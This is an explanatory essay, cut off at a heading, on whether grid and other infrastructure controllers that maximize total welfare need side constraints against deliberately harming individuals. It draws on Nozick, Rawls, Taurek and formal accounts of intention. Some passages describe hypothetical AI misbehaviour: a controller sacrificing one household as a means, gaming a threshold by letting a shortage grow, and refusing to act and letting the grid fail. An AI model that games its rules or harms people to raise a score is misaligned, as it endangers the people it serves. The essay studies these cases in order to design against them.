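# Side constraints against deliberately harming individuals in infrastructure controllers that optimize aggregate welfare

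## What is a side constraint, and why might a controller need one?

A side constraint is a limit on what an agent may do that holds even when breaking it would do more good. The term comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a book about what a state may do to individuals. Engineers now face a similar question with the software that runs power grids, traffic signals and hospital queues. This software is a controller, a program that observes a system and repeatedly chooses actions that change it. Its designers usually give it an aggregate objective, a single number summed over many people, such as energy served or lives saved, and it chooses actions to maximize that number.

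Total welfare can rise while one person fares very badly. Kasy (2024), in *The Political Economy of AI*, argues that because AI systems maximize one measurable objective and people have divergent interests, the systems' actions almost always produce winners and losers. Any judgement about society as a whole then has to trade one person's loss against another's gain. Kasy discusses AI in general, with examples including hiring, bail and credit, and proposes democratic control over what the systems maximize. A side constraint instead leaves the objective unchanged and rules out some of the ways of pursuing it.

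### How a controller chooses

The standard model of a controller is the Markov decision process. At each step, the controller observes the state of the system, $s_t$: which lines carry power, how much each district draws, and how cold it is outside. It then takes an action, $a_t$, such as opening a switch. The system moves to a new state, $s_{t+1}$, and the controller receives a number called the reward, $r_t$.

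Formally the model has five parts, which *Of Mice and Machines* (2025), a comparison of how mice and software agents learn, sets out in the usual notation. There is a set of states $S$ and a set of actions $A$. Transition probabilities $P(s'|s,a)$ give the chance of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. A reward function $r(s,a)$ scores each action in each state. Last comes a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, which makes a reward count for less the later it arrives. A policy, $\pi$, is the rule by which the controller chooses an action in each state, and the best policy is the one with the highest $J(\pi)$, the total that the controller can expect to collect by following it once later rewards are discounted:

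$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(s_0,a_0) + \gamma\, r(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2\, r(s_2,a_2) + \cdots \,\big]$$

The sum in this formula runs over time. An aggregate objective adds a second sum, over people, inside the reward: $r(s,a) = \sum_i w_i(s,a)$, where $w_i$ is the welfare of person $i$ at that step. This second sum produces a single number, so a loss of 50 units to one household and a loss of one unit to each of 50 households give the same reward, and nothing later in the calculation distinguishes them.

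In reinforcement learning, the consequences are hard to foresee because nobody writes the program's policy. Designers choose the reward, and the program learns by trial and error which actions raise it. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) points out that the program often starts without full knowledge of the reward structure. An action that no engineer considered can end up in the policy because it scores well.

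According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), the state should contain all the information a decision requires, which is hard to achieve on a real grid. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes the state of the world from the internal state that the controller builds from its observations. Modellers assume the two are the same only as a simplification. If no observation records that someone in a flat depends on a ventilator, neither the objective nor any constraint can account for the danger to that person.

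### Constraints and goals

Designers who think that wrongly harming people is very bad could build this into the controller's objective by having it minimize the number of rights violations. Nozick called this approach a "utilitarianism of rights" and argued that rights do not belong in the objective. *Constraints on Action*, a University at Buffalo course module, contrasts it with his own proposal to treat rights "as side constraints upon the actions to be done".

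A side constraint and a goal of minimizing violations require different choices when one violation would prevent several. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* gives an example in which A can stop W from killing X, Y and Z only by killing B. If the goal is to minimize killings, A should kill B. Under a side constraint against killing, A may not, because A complies only by not killing B, even if W then violates the constraint three times. Preston-Roedder's *Civic Trust* defines a constraint as a moral principle that people should not violate even when a violation is the only way to prevent further, similar violations or some greater evil.

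The same thing can happen on a grid if a saboteur is about to black out three households and the controller could prevent this by wrongly cutting off one. If the reward is −1 for every household that anyone wrongly cuts off, intervening scores −1 and holding back scores −3, so the controller cuts off the one household. A side constraint would have excluded that action before the controller scored its options.

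A controller can pursue a goal while obeying constraints. Nozick's rule is to choose, among the acts that violate no constraint, the one that best serves the goal. In the notation above, let $\Pi_C$ be the set of policies that never take a forbidden action. The controller looks for the policy in $\Pi_C$ with the highest $J(\pi)$, even if a policy outside $\Pi_C$ scores higher. *On Consequentialism and Fairness* (2020) likewise describes deontological theories, which hold that certain restrictions on action apply from the outset, as constraints on the space of actions or policies. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* applies the idea to learning software. The agent's mission is expressed as a reward to maximize, and the designer must find the policy that best accomplishes the mission among those that satisfy the norms.

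A person can always obey Nozick's side constraints by doing nothing, but a controller may not be able to obey its own that way. Course notes from Pomona College's *PHILOSOPHY 33* discuss a sheriff who could save several innocent people by killing one. According to the notes, Nozick sees no dilemma here because the sheriff has a duty not to kill but no duty to prevent others from killing. In a power shortage, doing nothing is one of the controller's actions, and possibly the worst one, since the whole grid may fail. So whoever writes side constraints for a grid has to check that the constraints permit at least one action in every state the grid might reach.

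A designer must also choose how firm the constraints should be. Brink (2023), in *Two Conceptions of Rights*, separates absolute constraints, which hold however much good is at stake, from moderate ones, which give way once the good to be produced or the harm to be avoided is large enough. A moderate constraint can explain why a surgeon may not kill one patient to save two, without implying that nobody could ever kill one innocent person to save a vast number. Nozick hesitated to make constraints absolute, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records that he left room in a footnote for an exception to avert "catastrophic moral horror". A designer who wants a moderate constraint in software must specify in advance, in numbers, where it stops applying.

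Keeping the constraint separate from the objective could also simplify regulation. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022) gives the example of a machine whose goal is to keep a house clean and whose side constraints are not to harm visitors or damage their property. Because systems with different goals can share the same constraints, a regulator could write them once, as a separate requirement with technical standards attached. The same prohibition could in principle apply to a grid, a road network and a hospital, even though each maximizes something different.

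*Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) observes that most reinforcement-learning work on value alignment imagines an agent that maximizes some nonmoral reward under ethical constraints. One of its examples is a game-playing agent that learns from demonstrations that it should not eat ghosts, and gives up points when it obeys. Infrastructure is different because other people lose power when a grid controller obeys its constraint. Human welfare is at stake on both sides of the choice, so the case for side constraints in infrastructure is open to serious dispute.

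### An evening power shortage

The following case is fictional and uses round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy. On a winter evening, electricity demand is about to exceed supply. A controller has to shed load, which means deliberately cutting off some customers to keep the rest of the grid running. It has three options, each of which would end the shortage, and it chooses the one with the lowest total welfare loss.

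The controller can cut a large feeder, a line that supplies a whole district. A thousand homes then lose one unit of welfare each, for a total of 1,000.

The controller can cut a smaller feeder with 400 homes, each of which also loses one unit. But one resident on this feeder depends on a home ventilator and has a 50% chance of dying without power. A death counts as 500 units in the objective, so the total expected loss is 400 + 0.5 × 500 = 650 units.

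Or it can cut off one well-known household. A single house uses far too little electricity to matter, but publicity about its hardship leads so many other people to turn things off that the shortage ends. The household has a wretched but not dangerous evening, and the total is 50.

The household is the best choice under the aggregate objective by a wide margin. A controller that had learned how the public responds to news of hardship would choose it just by comparing the three totals, without any malfunction or any instruction to make an example of someone.

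Suppose the controller also has a ban on harm as a means, which forbids any plan that relies on someone's harm to reach its goal. Deciding whether a plan relies on harm calls for a formal test, but here it is enough to check roughly whether the plan would still work without the harm. If the household had a large battery in the cellar, it would have no hardship to report, nobody else would save power, and the plan would fail. The plan therefore relies on the household's suffering, and the ban rules it out. If the 400 homes on the small feeder had batteries, cutting the line would still relieve the grid just as well. The ventilator user's death is a foreseen side effect, meaning harm that the controller's model predicts but that does nothing to achieve the goal. The controller then compares the two remaining options, 650 and 1,000, and cuts the small feeder.

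Many people will find this worse than what the ban prevented. A rule meant to protect individuals has worked as written, yet it has spared one household a miserable evening and exposed someone else to an even chance of death. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) includes a written constitution for a "deontological" AI agent that draws the same line. It prohibits harm intended as a means or an end, but calls harm foreseen as a side effect "potentially permissible". The word "potentially" leaves room for a further rule, which is needed to protect the ventilator user.

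A per-person risk cap, which limits the probability of serious harm that any one person may be made to bear, would rule out the small feeder. If the cap were one in 10,000, for example, the resident's 50% risk would be 5,000 times the cap. With the ban still in force, only the large feeder would remain. The ban is still needed because cutting off the household causes an unpleasant evening but not serious harm, so a controller with only the cap would go back to doing that.

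| Rules in force | Options left | Choice | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | all three | single household | 50 |
| Ban on harm as a means | small feeder, large feeder | small feeder | 650 |
| Risk cap | single household, large feeder | single household | 50 |
| Ban and risk cap | large feeder | large feeder | 1,000 |

The three choices rest on different principles. Under the first, only the total matters. The ban rests on the Kantian principle, which Nozick adopted, that nobody may use a person for the sake of others, so it depends on the part a harm plays in the plan. The cap limits the danger to any one person, whatever part that danger plays in the plan. Nozick's chapter on risk gives the cap some indirect support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that he allowed some intrusions on people's rights without their consent as long as those people receive due compensation,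 but ruled them out where compensation is impossible, as it is when the intrusion kills. A utility can compensate a thousand homes for an evening without power, but not a ventilator user who has died. A numerical cap still differs from Nozick's rule, and someone has to justify the number.

The example counts a death as only 500 units, and a higher weight would protect the ventilator user only if the alternative were not too large. Above 1,200, the small feeder's total exceeds 1,000, and the controller chooses the large feeder even without a cap. At 10,000, the small feeder's total is 5,400, but if the large feeder served 6,000 homes instead of 1,000, the controller would again choose the small one. No weight on death protects the well-known household, whose members are in no danger of dying. Protecting them would require a separate penalty, subtracted from the objective whenever the controller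 uses someone's hardship in this way. A penalty of 500 brings the household's total to 550, which is still the lowest of the three. The penalty would have to exceed 600 to change the choice on this evening, and 600 would not be enough on an evening with more homes at stake on both feeders.

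## Why forbid harming one person when more people would gain?

In the fictional power shortage, the ban on using harm as a means and the risk cap together increased the welfare loss from 50 units to 1,000. Anyone who supports those rules has to explain why a thousand homes should lose power to spare one household and one ventilator user.

### Separate persons

John Rawls gave the best-known explanation in *Justice as Fairness*, the opening chapter of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he objects that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". He suggests that adding up welfare seems natural because one person may sensibly accept a loss today for a larger gain later. A utilitarian, who thinks institutions are just when they produce the greatest total satisfaction, applies the same reasoning to a whole society and lets one person's gain outweigh another's loss,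 but a society is not one person. The utilitarian's ideal legislator, as Rawls describes him, takes on everyone's desires as if they were his own, weighs them, and allocates scarce goods to satisfy them as fully as possible, so that justice becomes "a question of efficient administration". This description fits a grid controller with an aggregate objective quite well.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick notes that a dental patient who endures the drill also gets the healthy tooth. When a society sacrifices one member for the rest, no larger being suffers the loss and enjoys the gain. "There are only individual people", he writes, and the person sacrificed gets nothing that makes up for it. He thinks a state has even less right than anyone else to impose such a sacrifice, because it claims the allegiance of all its citizens and so must stay neutral between them. A monopoly grid is in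 a similar position, since its customers cannot easily leave.

The separateness of persons explains what is wrong with calling the household's miserable evening a price that "we" pay. It is less helpful when every option leaves somebody worse off, because there are separate persons on both feeders. One defender of aggregation, whose reply to Rawls appears on a page of quotations headed *fairness*, finds the objection hard to understand. He or she gives the example of a doctor who can relieve either one patient's severe pain or the moderate pain of five others. Helping the one also leaves five distinct people in pain, and respecting their separateness does not require the doctor to ignore them.

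Rawls's argument also may not extend to electricity. The protections he treats as settled are the liberties of equal citizenship, which do not obviously include a heated flat. He also warns that principles made for a society's basic institutions may not suit smaller arrangements.

### From a right to refuse to a right not to be used

Nozick says little to defend his constraints beyond this idea of separate lives. Mack (2009), in *Individualism and Libertarian Rights*, tries to supply the missing argument. He starts from a prerogative, a permission to put one's own interests first even when a sacrifice would do more good overall. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler accepts this prerogative but doubts that constraints follow from it. In Scheffler's version, a person may refuse a sacrifice if their loss, multiplied by some number $M$, is at least as large as the net gain to the world. Suppose $M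 = 4$ and each life counts as 1. If A's organs would save three strangers, the net gain is 2 and A's death counts as 4, so A may refuse. If they would save six, the net gain is 5, and A must give them up.

Mack points out that A's prerogative to refuse does not forbid a surgeon from taking her organs by force, since the surgeon would be doing what is best overall. If the purpose of the prerogative is to free people from having to live for the sake of the total, it fails unless others also have a duty not to interfere. Scheffler's formula also lets A take organs from three healthy strangers to save herself, a difficulty that Shelly Kagan noticed. Mack answers that a prerogative covers what people do with themselves, not what they do with others.

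People who reject the prerogative will not accept this argument. Others may accept the prerogative for a more modest reason, such as a belief that morality should not demand too much of people, which has no bearing on what a surgeon may do. Even if Mack is right, the rights he derives cover only one's own person and property. They would stop a controller from draining a household's own battery without consent, but they would not entitle the household to a supply of electricity.

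### The paradox of deontology

A side constraint forbids a killing even when that killing would prevent several others. *The Cost of Constraints* (2021) describes a protagonist who can stop five murders only by killing a sixth person. If murder is bad enough to forbid, it seems strange to insist on an outcome with five murders instead of one.

The most popular reply is that constraints are agent-relative, meaning that each agent has a duty not to kill rather than a duty to minimize killings. Critics find this self-absorbed, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics*, because the agent avoids killing anyone himself while five people die. *Why deontologists should reject agent-relative value and embrace agent-relative accountability* (2020) takes this complaint seriously and argues that deontologists should not base constraints on any special value of an agent's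 own clean record. The reply is even odder when applied to software, because a grid controller has no conscience to protect. It makes more sense if the agent is the utility, which has to answer for what its equipment does to people.

Other deontologists start from the victim's right not to be used as a mere means to other people's benefit. But if Mary's and Susan's rights matter as much as John's, why not violate John's to protect both of theirs? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that people who believe in such rights should also treat the matching duties as personal to each agent.

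A more radical reply denies that wrongs add up at all, because nobody suffers the combined wrong. This is hard to reconcile with the famous example of a runaway trolley that will kill five workers unless someone turns it onto a siding, where it will kill one. Most people think it is permissible to turn it. But if harms to different people cannot be summed, five deaths are no worse than one, and there is no reason to turn the trolley.

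Joseph Raz's idea of a "protected reason" avoids that problem. Such a norm gives people a reason to comply and also keeps opposing reasons from counting as they usually would. Software that deletes forbidden actions before scoring the rest works similarly. But programmers can forbid an action for a bad reason, so this similarity does not justify any particular prohibition.

The strict version of the puzzle, in which violating one person's rights would prevent more violations, does not arise in an ordinary power shortage, because a cold spell violates nobody's rights. It can arise with a saboteur, or with the controller's own future conduct. Suppose that wrongly cutting off one household tonight would keep the controller from wrongly cutting off three tomorrow. D’Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, notes that several philosophers would tell a person to commit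 the one violation now to avoid committing more later. An engineer has to take a side, because a limit on the expected number of violations per year would allow tonight's cut, while a state-wise constraint, which must hold at every step, would forbid it.

### The case for counting people

Rawls concedes that maximizing total satisfaction has an undeniable initial appeal. An aggregate objective can give a rich customer's hour of warmth the same weight as a poor customer's, and it still counts the interests of the person who loses out. If a controller does not add up harms, those harms still occur, and the people who bear the extra ones also have a grievance.

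This argument is strongest for a public controller, which cannot avoid the choice in a shortage by doing nothing. Whether it cuts supply to the north or the south of a city, it harms the people there. Every traffic-signal plan gives time to some road users and takes it from others. If someone will suffer whatever the controller does, a bare rule against causing harm cannot guide it, and reducing the total harm is an obvious thing to try.

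A controller that ignores how many people each choice would harm could let more people die. Suppose that one evening in each of 100 towns, a controller must cut one of two power lines. In every town, five ventilator users live on one line and one lives on the other, and each has a 20% chance of dying without power. If the controller always cuts the line with one user, about 20 people die. If it tosses a coin in each town, about 60 die. Before anyone knows which line they will be on, always cutting the line with one user lowers each user's risk from 10% to about 3%, so all 600 have a reason to want that policy.

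In his 1977 essay "Should the Numbers Count?", John Taurek defended tossing a coin to decide whether to save one person or a larger group. His main case, as Lawlor retells it in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, concerns a scarce drug. David needs the whole supply to survive, while five other people need only a fifth each. Otsuka (2000), in *Scanlon and the claims of the many versus the one*, explains Taurek's reasoning that equal concern and respect require giving each person an equal and positive chance, and that a policy of saving the greater number gives David none. Taurek also denied that suffering adds up across people, since any number of people can have a minor headache without anyone having a migraine.

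Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, reconstructs another of Taurek's arguments, about a choice between saving X's life and saving Y's arm. Y would be permitted to save his own arm if the choice were his. Taurek assumes that our duties in this choice are the same as Y's, and concludes that we are not obliged to save X's life either. Parfit asks whether there might be a relevant difference between Y and the rest of us. A grid controller clearly differs from Y, because it has nothing of its own at stake. Any permission people may have to favour themselves therefore does not allow a public utility to favour one customer over another.

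Few deontologists fully accept Taurek's view. A weighted lottery, in which the five have a five-in-six chance of being saved, would reduce the deaths in the hundred towns to about 33. Lawlor holds that numbers matter but are not always decisive.

Thomas Scanlon's contractualism offers a way to count some harms without counting all of them. It holds that an act is wrong if it would be ruled out by any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Only individuals can object to a principle, so a thousand people facing a cold evening cannot pool their complaints into one that outweighs a death. When each person faces the same harm, many deontologists would still save the larger group, because tossing a coin between one person and two treats the second of the two as if they made no difference. Critics reply that this second person's claim decides the matter only when combined with the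 claim of the other person in the pair, which looks like adding claims together.

D'Alessandro explains that Scanlon and Frances Kamm combine their theories with partial aggregation. Partial aggregationists often hold that saving some number of people from paralysis can outweigh saving one from death, but that preventing headaches cannot, however many people would have them. On the grid, this would settle the choice between feeders in the ventilator user's favour whether the large feeder served 1,000 homes or a million. No finite weight on death could guarantee that result. Yet utilities send crews out in storms to restore power to people who are merely uncomfortable, and over enough trips a crew member will die. Partial aggregationists need to explain why that is acceptable.

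Aggregating welfare raises the problem of what to count. Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, asks why, if satisfying preferences is all that matters, one should not feed a few Christians to the lions once enough Romans want to watch. A utilitarian could refuse to count pleasure in other people's suffering, but that would not protect the well-known household, because nobody enjoys its hardship and the benefit comes from neighbours turning off their heaters.

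A utilitarian might still install the ban for fear that the controller's estimates are wrong. Philosophers often object that someone who follows a rule for the sake of its results has no reason to obey it when breaking it would do more good. This objection has less force against software, because the designer writes the rule months before the shortage, does not know which of the controller's predictions will be wrong, and cannot intervene when it acts. If controllers that predict a large gain from using someone are often mistaken, forbidding the whole class of actions could increase total welfare. That is an empirical question, and a utilitarian would drop the ban if the controllers were not often mistaken.

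### When constraints yield to catastrophe

Suppose torturing one innocent person would save a million others from a hidden nuclear device. Someone who accepts what Brink calls moderate constraints would allow the torture. This position is also known as threshold deontology. The threshold may be fixed, for example at a thousand lives saved, or it may be higher for graver wrongs.

It is hard to say why the threshold should be a thousand lives rather than nine hundred or two thousand. Larry Alexander also found that if 999 people are in danger, endangering one more would make it permissible to kill an innocent person to save all 1,000. A learning controller could discover this as a strategy. Suppose the ban on using a household lapses once 10,000 homes face a blackout, and 9,900 do. If the controller waited a minute for the shortage to grow, it could use the household and get a better score.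 To prevent this, a designer could tie the threshold to something the controller cannot influence, or have a human operator declare the emergency.

A sliding threshold has a different weakness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that it may give the same verdicts as a form of consequentialism that puts extra weight on the agent's own wrongs. In software, that extra weight would amount to a penalty, and a large enough gain outweighs any finite penalty. *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* describes a tool lent on condition that the borrower not misuse it unless the gain exceeds a set amount. The tool is not completely the borrower's, but it is still a tool. By the same reasoning, a person whom a controller may sacrifice for a gain above a set amount remains partly a resource for others.

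An absolute ban would forbid a controller from deliberately harming one household even if that were the only way to prevent a full grid collapse, which could cut off water pumps and every home ventilator at once. A designer who rejects any threshold for lifting the ban has to accept that outcome.

### Is cutting the power doing harm or allowing it?

Many deontologists think constraints apply mainly to doing harm, such as killing a baby by holding its head under water. They think good enough consequences can justify allowing harm, such as failing to save a baby lying face down in a puddle. Critics such as James Rachels see no moral difference between the two. If there is a difference, the case for a constraint against load shedding depends heavily on whether it counts as doing harm or allowing it.

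Opening a switch to cut someone's power may count as allowing harm rather than doing it, even though it is an action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a kind of allowing in which an agent removes a victim's defence against death and thereby returns the victim to a morally appropriate baseline. The example is a medical team that disconnects equipment it had earlier attached, when it could justifiably have given that equipment to another patient. A utility that cuts a feeder likewise withdraws something it was providing and uses it to keep others supplied. Whether the comparison holds depends on the baseline. The utility has stopped helping if the baseline is a home without grid power, but it has taken something away if the baseline is the supply that a ventilator user pays for and has built their medical care around.

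Ordinary load shedding can be described as less than doing harm in two other ways. The controller may be redirecting an existing threat from the whole grid to one district, like the person who turns the trolley. Or it may only be speeding up a loss, if the grid would have failed within the hour and cut power to the ventilator anyway. Neither description fits the well-known household. Cutting it off barely reduces the load, so the controller would be creating a new hardship in order to make use of it.

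A red light is harder to classify. Drivers must obey it, so when it stops an ambulance, the controller is blocking help that was already on its way. That seems closer to doing harm than to declining to help. But the road is shared, and the green light in the other direction may be letting a second ambulance through. Here too the verdict depends on the baseline, because the light delays drivers compared with an empty road but may protect them compared with a junction that has no signals.

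Software adds a further complication because a programmer can turn an action into an omission. One version of a controller sends a command to cut power to district 7. Another supplies each district for ten minutes at a time and does not renew district 7's supply. District 7 loses power either way. Leo Katz calls this sort of legalistic manoeuvre "avoision". A constraint that covered only commands to disconnect would encourage programmers to use it.

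One could avoid the problem by holding the controller responsible for every outcome it could have changed. That suits a machine whose whole job is control, but in a shortage every option might violate the constraint. A workable constraint would name the effects on people that it forbids, state the baseline for measuring them, and be narrow enough to permit at least one option.

### Identified and statistical victims

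Suppose a controller can either expose one known person to a 50% chance of death or expose each of 5,000 people to a 1 in 10,000 chance. The expected number of deaths is 0.5 in both cases. The second option may kill a statistical victim, someone nobody can identify when the controller decides.

Some people hold that it makes no moral difference whether a victim can be named in advance. A statistical victim will turn out to be a particular person with a grieving family, and a policy that spends more to save known people will save fewer people for the same money. It would also be odd if a utility could weaken its duty to ventilator users by deleting the register that lists them. Cost-benefit analysis reflects this view. The US Environmental Protection Agency uses a "value of a statistical life", which Eckersley explains in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* as a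 price based on what people would pay to avoid similar risks.

The opposing view rests on the size of the risk, not on whether we know who bears it. A contractualist compares people's objections one at a time. The known person can object to a 50% chance of death, while the strongest objection on the other side is to a chance 5,000 times smaller. That person can easily reject a principle that exposes them to such a risk to spare each of the others so little. Charlotte Unruh, whose view D'Alessandro endorses, argues that when an action raises nobody's prior risk of harm, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. A fair rotation of outages might meet that condition, but cutting the same vulnerable person's feeder every time would not.

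Spreading risk thinly still kills people. If a utility took the second option a thousand times, about 500 people would die. None of them would have had a strong complaint beforehand, but each would have lost as much as the ventilator user. Contractualists disagree about whether to judge a complaint by the risk a person faced or by what happened to them. Judging only by results makes it hard to permit useful activities that will eventually kill someone, but judging only by risk allows any number of deaths as long as the danger is spread widely enough. A per-person risk cap is based only on risk, so it needs a separate limit on total deaths.

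A risk can also be concentrated on one person whom the utility cannot identify. Suppose the utility knows that one of the 400 homes on the small feeder contains a ventilator user but does not know which. From its records, the chance of a death in any given home is 0.5/400, or one in 800. On a feeder with 10,000 homes, it would be one in 20,000, and a cap of one in 10,000 would allow the cut even though the user's risk is still 50%. Because a gap in the records can remove the user's protection in this way, a cap of this kind needs a matching duty to find out who is at risk.

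### Two warnings about AI, applied to a grid

D'Alessandro argues that giving a powerful AI deontological rules would not by itself make it safe. He distinguishes moral alignment, where a plausible set of moral rules guides the system's behaviour, from safety, where the system does not unduly endanger people. His main worry is that a morally aligned AI could cause human extinction. Many deontologists think the reasons against harming are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting. Because every new life will contain some pain, an AI that applied this principle strictly could conclude that having children is wrong and try to stop people from doing so by sterilizing them or talking them out of it.

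Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill make a related argument that the rules lead to paralysis. Everyday actions slightly change when people conceive children, and so change who will exist. An agent that takes such an action helps to cause everything those people later suffer and inflict, while an agent that does nothing merely allows whatever harm occurs. The safest course under the rules is then to do as little as possible.

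A controller that can only open and close switches cannot sterilize or persuade anyone, and D'Alessandro himself allows that moral rules may be useful in less capable or more specialized systems. But what a controller can do depends on what the operator connects to it. If it also writes messages to customers, it has a little of the persuasive power he worries about.

Some of his argument carries over to the grid. A controller that treated switching as doing harm and inaction as merely allowing it could refuse to shed load and let the whole system fail. D'Alessandro also notes that the weighted lottery, if used to choose between human extinction and the loss of half the population, would pick extinction one time in three. On a grid, it would black out the entire city one time in three when it could have blacked out half. He adds that a bare prohibition gives no way to choose the less harmful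 of two forbidden acts. A controller therefore needs a ranking to fall back on when every option breaks a rule. It also needs a way to handle prohibited outcomes that are possible but not certain, which is a problem for any run-time filter.

Eckersley attacks the other half of the design, the single objective. He draws on the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius's theorems about ranking populations, one of which shows that any complete ranking must accept at least one of six unattractive conclusions. One of these is that for any population of very happy people, some much larger population with lives barely worth living is better. The proofs construct a cycle of populations in which the ethical principles require each to be better than the next. Eckersley concludes that high-stakes systems should not use a utility function in the strict mathematical sense, meaning a score that ranks every outcome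 against every other.

Eckersley anticipates the reply that present systems make only small changes to the world, and answers that bureaucracies and decision-support tools already face the same tensions. For a grid on a given evening, the reply is stronger than he allows, because Arrhenius's theorems compare populations of different sizes and load shedding hardly changes how many people there are. Average welfare is total welfare divided by the number of people, $N$, so while $N$ stays fixed the two rank every option identically and one of the conflicts behind the theorems disappears. The total can still conflict with the welfare of the worst off, but a designer can rank all the options consistently, for example by adding up the square roots of people's welfare so that losses to the badly off count for more. Eckersley's argument has more force in medicine, where a system that allocates doctors'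 time and laboratory tests may affect people's fertility as well as their survival.

Eckersley proposes making the controller's objective uncertain. The controller could treat some pairs of outcomes as impossible to compare, or assign probabilities to which is better. This does not remove the conflict. Eckersley proves that if the principles form a cycle of $n+1$ steps, the controller must have a probability of at least $1/(n+1)$ of violating some particular principle, which is 25% for a cycle of four steps. Tasioulas reaches a similar position without theorems, arguing that some values have no common measure and that a hard choice may have several acceptable answers but no best one.

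Neither argument shows that any action should be off limits. A controller with an uncertain objective could still calculate that using the well-known household is probably best, and do it. Eckersley suggests several responses to doubt, including doing nothing, choosing at random and asking a human. In a shortage that unfolds within seconds, doing nothing may be the worst option and there is no time to ask. A utility could instead ask people about the hard cases in the summer and program their answers before winter.

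## When is an optimizer's harm deliberate, and when is it aimed at someone?

In the evening shortage, a ban on using harm as a means protected the well-known household. The only test of whether a plan relied on harm was to imagine that the victims had batteries. An engineer needs a more exact test, a definition of harm, and a way to tell whether a controller is singling somebody out.

### The doctrine of double effect

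The ban comes from the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a side effect even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to the same end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* credits the idea to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that a person may kill an attacker while intending only to save their own life, provided they use no more force than they need. In 1949 Joseph Mangan set out four conditions for an action that has both a good and a bad effect:

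1. The action is good in itself, or at least indifferent.
2. The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect does not produce the good one.
4. There is a proportionately serious reason for allowing the bad effect.

The usual example compares two wartime bombers. One kills civilians to break the enemy's morale. The other bombs a military target and expects the same number of civilians to die. Many people think the first acts wrongly and the second may not, although the death toll is equal.

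The doctrine does not excuse every harm that an agent foresees but does not intend. A doctor may not treat the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine, even if he aims only at relief, because relieving that pain is not a serious enough reason to cause death. Michael Walzer adds that people who cause harm as a side effect must accept some extra risk or burden to reduce it. For a utility, that could mean warning a ventilator user, or delivering a battery, before opening the switch.

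Critics doubt that means and side effects can be cleanly separated. A defender of the grid controller could say that it needed only the publicity and that the household's misery was a regrettable side effect. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no clear resolution. Joshua Knobe's experiments raise another difficulty, because they found that people are more likely to say someone brought about a result intentionally when they disapprove of it. If a panel of citizens decided that a controller had "meant" to hurt the household, their verdict might show only that they disliked what it did.

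T. M. Scanlon objects that an agent's intentions show how well the agent deliberated but do not settle whether the act was permissible. This objection seems less damaging when the agent is software. A side constraint is a designer's rule for how a program selects its actions, so the rule can properly forbid a fault in that selection.

### Turning intention into a calculation

Researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of intention. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) notes that Yoav Shoham and Kevin Leyton-Brown, in their textbook on multiagent systems, called the attempt to formalize it "the road to hell". One obstacle is that many logics of intention imply that agents intend everything that follows from what they intend, but people do not intend everything they foresee. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) calls this the problem of side-effects.

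The more promising definitions for a controller use a causal model, which describes a situation using variables and equations for how each variable depends on others. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, model the runaway trolley this way. Let $A = 1$ if the agent pulls the lever and 0 otherwise. The five people die if $O_1 = 1$, and $O_1 = 1 - A$. The one person on the siding dies if $O_2 = 1$, and $O_2 = A$. To find what would have happened otherwise, the modeller makes an intervention, which replaces one equation with a fixed value and leaves the rest alone. For instance, the modeller can set $O_2 = 0$ and ask whether the agent would still pull the lever if the person on the siding were certain to survive.

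*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention using such interventions. An agent intends to cause an outcome if another action would become just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to cause the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still want the fire even if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

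In symbols, let $\pi$ be the policy the agent follows, $\hat\pi$ an alternative, and $U$ the agent's total utility. Let $Y$ be a set of outcomes. The agent intends the outcomes in $Y$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[U \mid Y \text{ fixed as it would be under } \pi]$$

and no smaller set satisfies the same inequality. Sets are needed because people often act for several reasons at once. Alice gives to charity to help others, to impress her friends and to get a tax deduction, and would keep the money if she could have only one of these. All three belong to the set. The charity's newsletter, which she also receives, does not, because removing it leaves the inequality intact. The full definition also fixes each outcome only in the circumstances where the agent's choice brings it about.

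*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) notes that this definition describes behaviour and does not imply that the system has a mind. "Intends" has the same limited sense below.

The definition corrects one by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, who first use nearly the same inequality to identify the variables an agent acts in order to affect. They then say that the agent intends to bring about whichever possible value of those variables is best for it. Ward and colleagues illustrate the problem with a recommendation algorithm that scores a point whenever a user keeps watching. The algorithm can show addictive videos, but its best result comes when the user falls asleep with the app running, which sometimes happens for unrelated reasons. On the older definition, the algorithm intends the watching that happens while the user sleeps, which it cannot influence, but not the watching that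 it produces with addictive videos. The newer definition reverses both conclusions. It also guarantees that whenever an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision was a cause of that outcome according to its own model of the world.

### The evening shortage again

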